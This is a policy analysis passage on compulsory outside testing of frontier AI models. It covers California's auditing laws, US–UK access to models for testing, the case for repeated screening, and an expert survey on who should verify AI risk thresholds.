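California relies more on outside checks of what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's SB 53, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom took a step in this direction by signing one bill on how outside organisations may verify compliance and another creating a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. An expert group advising the state had also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, like that for people who test computer security, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group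 Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

Keeping auditors independent will be hard while so few people can do the work. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one California's Office of Emergency Services, and two have joined the funder Coefficient Giving. Rules on how soon auditors may take jobs with companies they have audited would help, but would also shrink the pool of auditors.

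Another government can also limit a testing programme's access to models. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, Britain risked losing early access to the most capable American models. A British law could require testing before a model went on sale in Britain, but it might not give AISI access to a model that the US government wanted kept in the United States. Countries that rely on each other's testers need an agreement that covers access to models as well as the sharing of results.

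### One test is not enough

AI models need repeated screening because retraining, new tools and better scaffolding all put old results out of date. Cancer screening is repeated for a similar reason, since someone who is healthy this year may have a tumour the next. By contrast, a newborn needs only one test for phenylketonuria because the child's genes will not change.

A test just before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did. Axios reports that some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

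Experts broadly favour repeated testing. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts when to check whether a system has crossed a threshold. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), average support was 1.46 for checks before release, 1.41 for checks at regular intervals and 1.30 for checks of every new version, but 0.83 for checks during training.

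Testing models repeatedly after release takes more capacity than testing them once. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, each stays in use for two years, and a law requires a full assessment at release and every six months afterwards. Each model then has four assessments, so testers have to do 160 a year instead of 40. If the three later checks were light tests that took a tenth of the work, the total would equal only 52 full assessments. A rise in a light test's score could then trigger a full assessment. This trigger only works if the light tests are still hard enough for scores to rise, so someone has to keep replacing them.

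The testing body also has to last. The US centre's loan covers only the 2025 and 2026 budget years, and no statute sets out its duties. The House bill would write them into law, and Transformer reports that this might also help the centre attract staff.

### What experts agree on

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to their survey in autumn 2024. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished, giving their views on up to 98 statements. Most invitees belonged to an expert network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers.

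| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether systems exceed them | 1.28 |
| State bodies should check | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check | 0.79 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
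| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute, which is how the EU and American state laws choose models to cover. They also disagreed about pausing development and about setting separate thresholds for open models. Their average rating of a strict rule against releasing any system above a risk threshold was exactly zero, mainly because current estimates of risk are unreliable. They agreed much more about who should do the checking than about what should follow a positive result, a gap that most of the laws share.

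Private-sector respondents were less supportive of outside oversight than everyone else. They averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for further scrutiny, while the others averaged 0.79. On notifying an independent public body when a system crosses a capability threshold, the averages were 0.50 and 1.33. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because there were few private-sector respondents and some may not have worked for companies that train models. The survey's percentages imply about 25 of them, and the comparison may have used only 12, since every average reported for them is a multiple of one-twelfth.

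The survey records the views of a well-informed and mostly Western group before the break-ins of 2026. It is not evidence that experts want compulsory testing, because it included no question about whether thresholds were desirable. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds were a good idea.

### What developers and the public will accept

Medical researchers can judge whether a test is acceptable by how many people take it. By that measure, testing is widely accepted among the leading American developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed agreements with the US centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But signing an agreement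 is easier than giving testers enough time, and the shrinking test periods suggest that developers accept testing mainly when it doesn't delay a release.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, and Anthropic has proposed independent testers with power to block a release. How a company responds when a decision goes against it is a better guide to acceptance than these requests. Anthropic obeyed the order to suspend Fable but publicly objected to it. Developers may accept compulsory testing in principle but still dispute each positive result, so a law needs an agreed standard of evidence and a quick appeal process.

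The Trump administration has been the more important opponent of mandatory rules. The president has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but in October a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents.

The wider public's view is harder to establish from this evidence. Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, five of whom suggested requiring outside evaluation through licensing or certification. People who respond to an online consultation about AI thresholds are probably unusually interested in the subject, so we can infer little from their answers about what everyone else thinks. Even a proper opinion poll could mislead if it asked only whether companies should have to test AI for safety, because respondents would give up nothing by agreeing. Pollsters could instead ask whether people would wait a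 month longer for a new model, or accept more refused requests, in return for a compulsory test.
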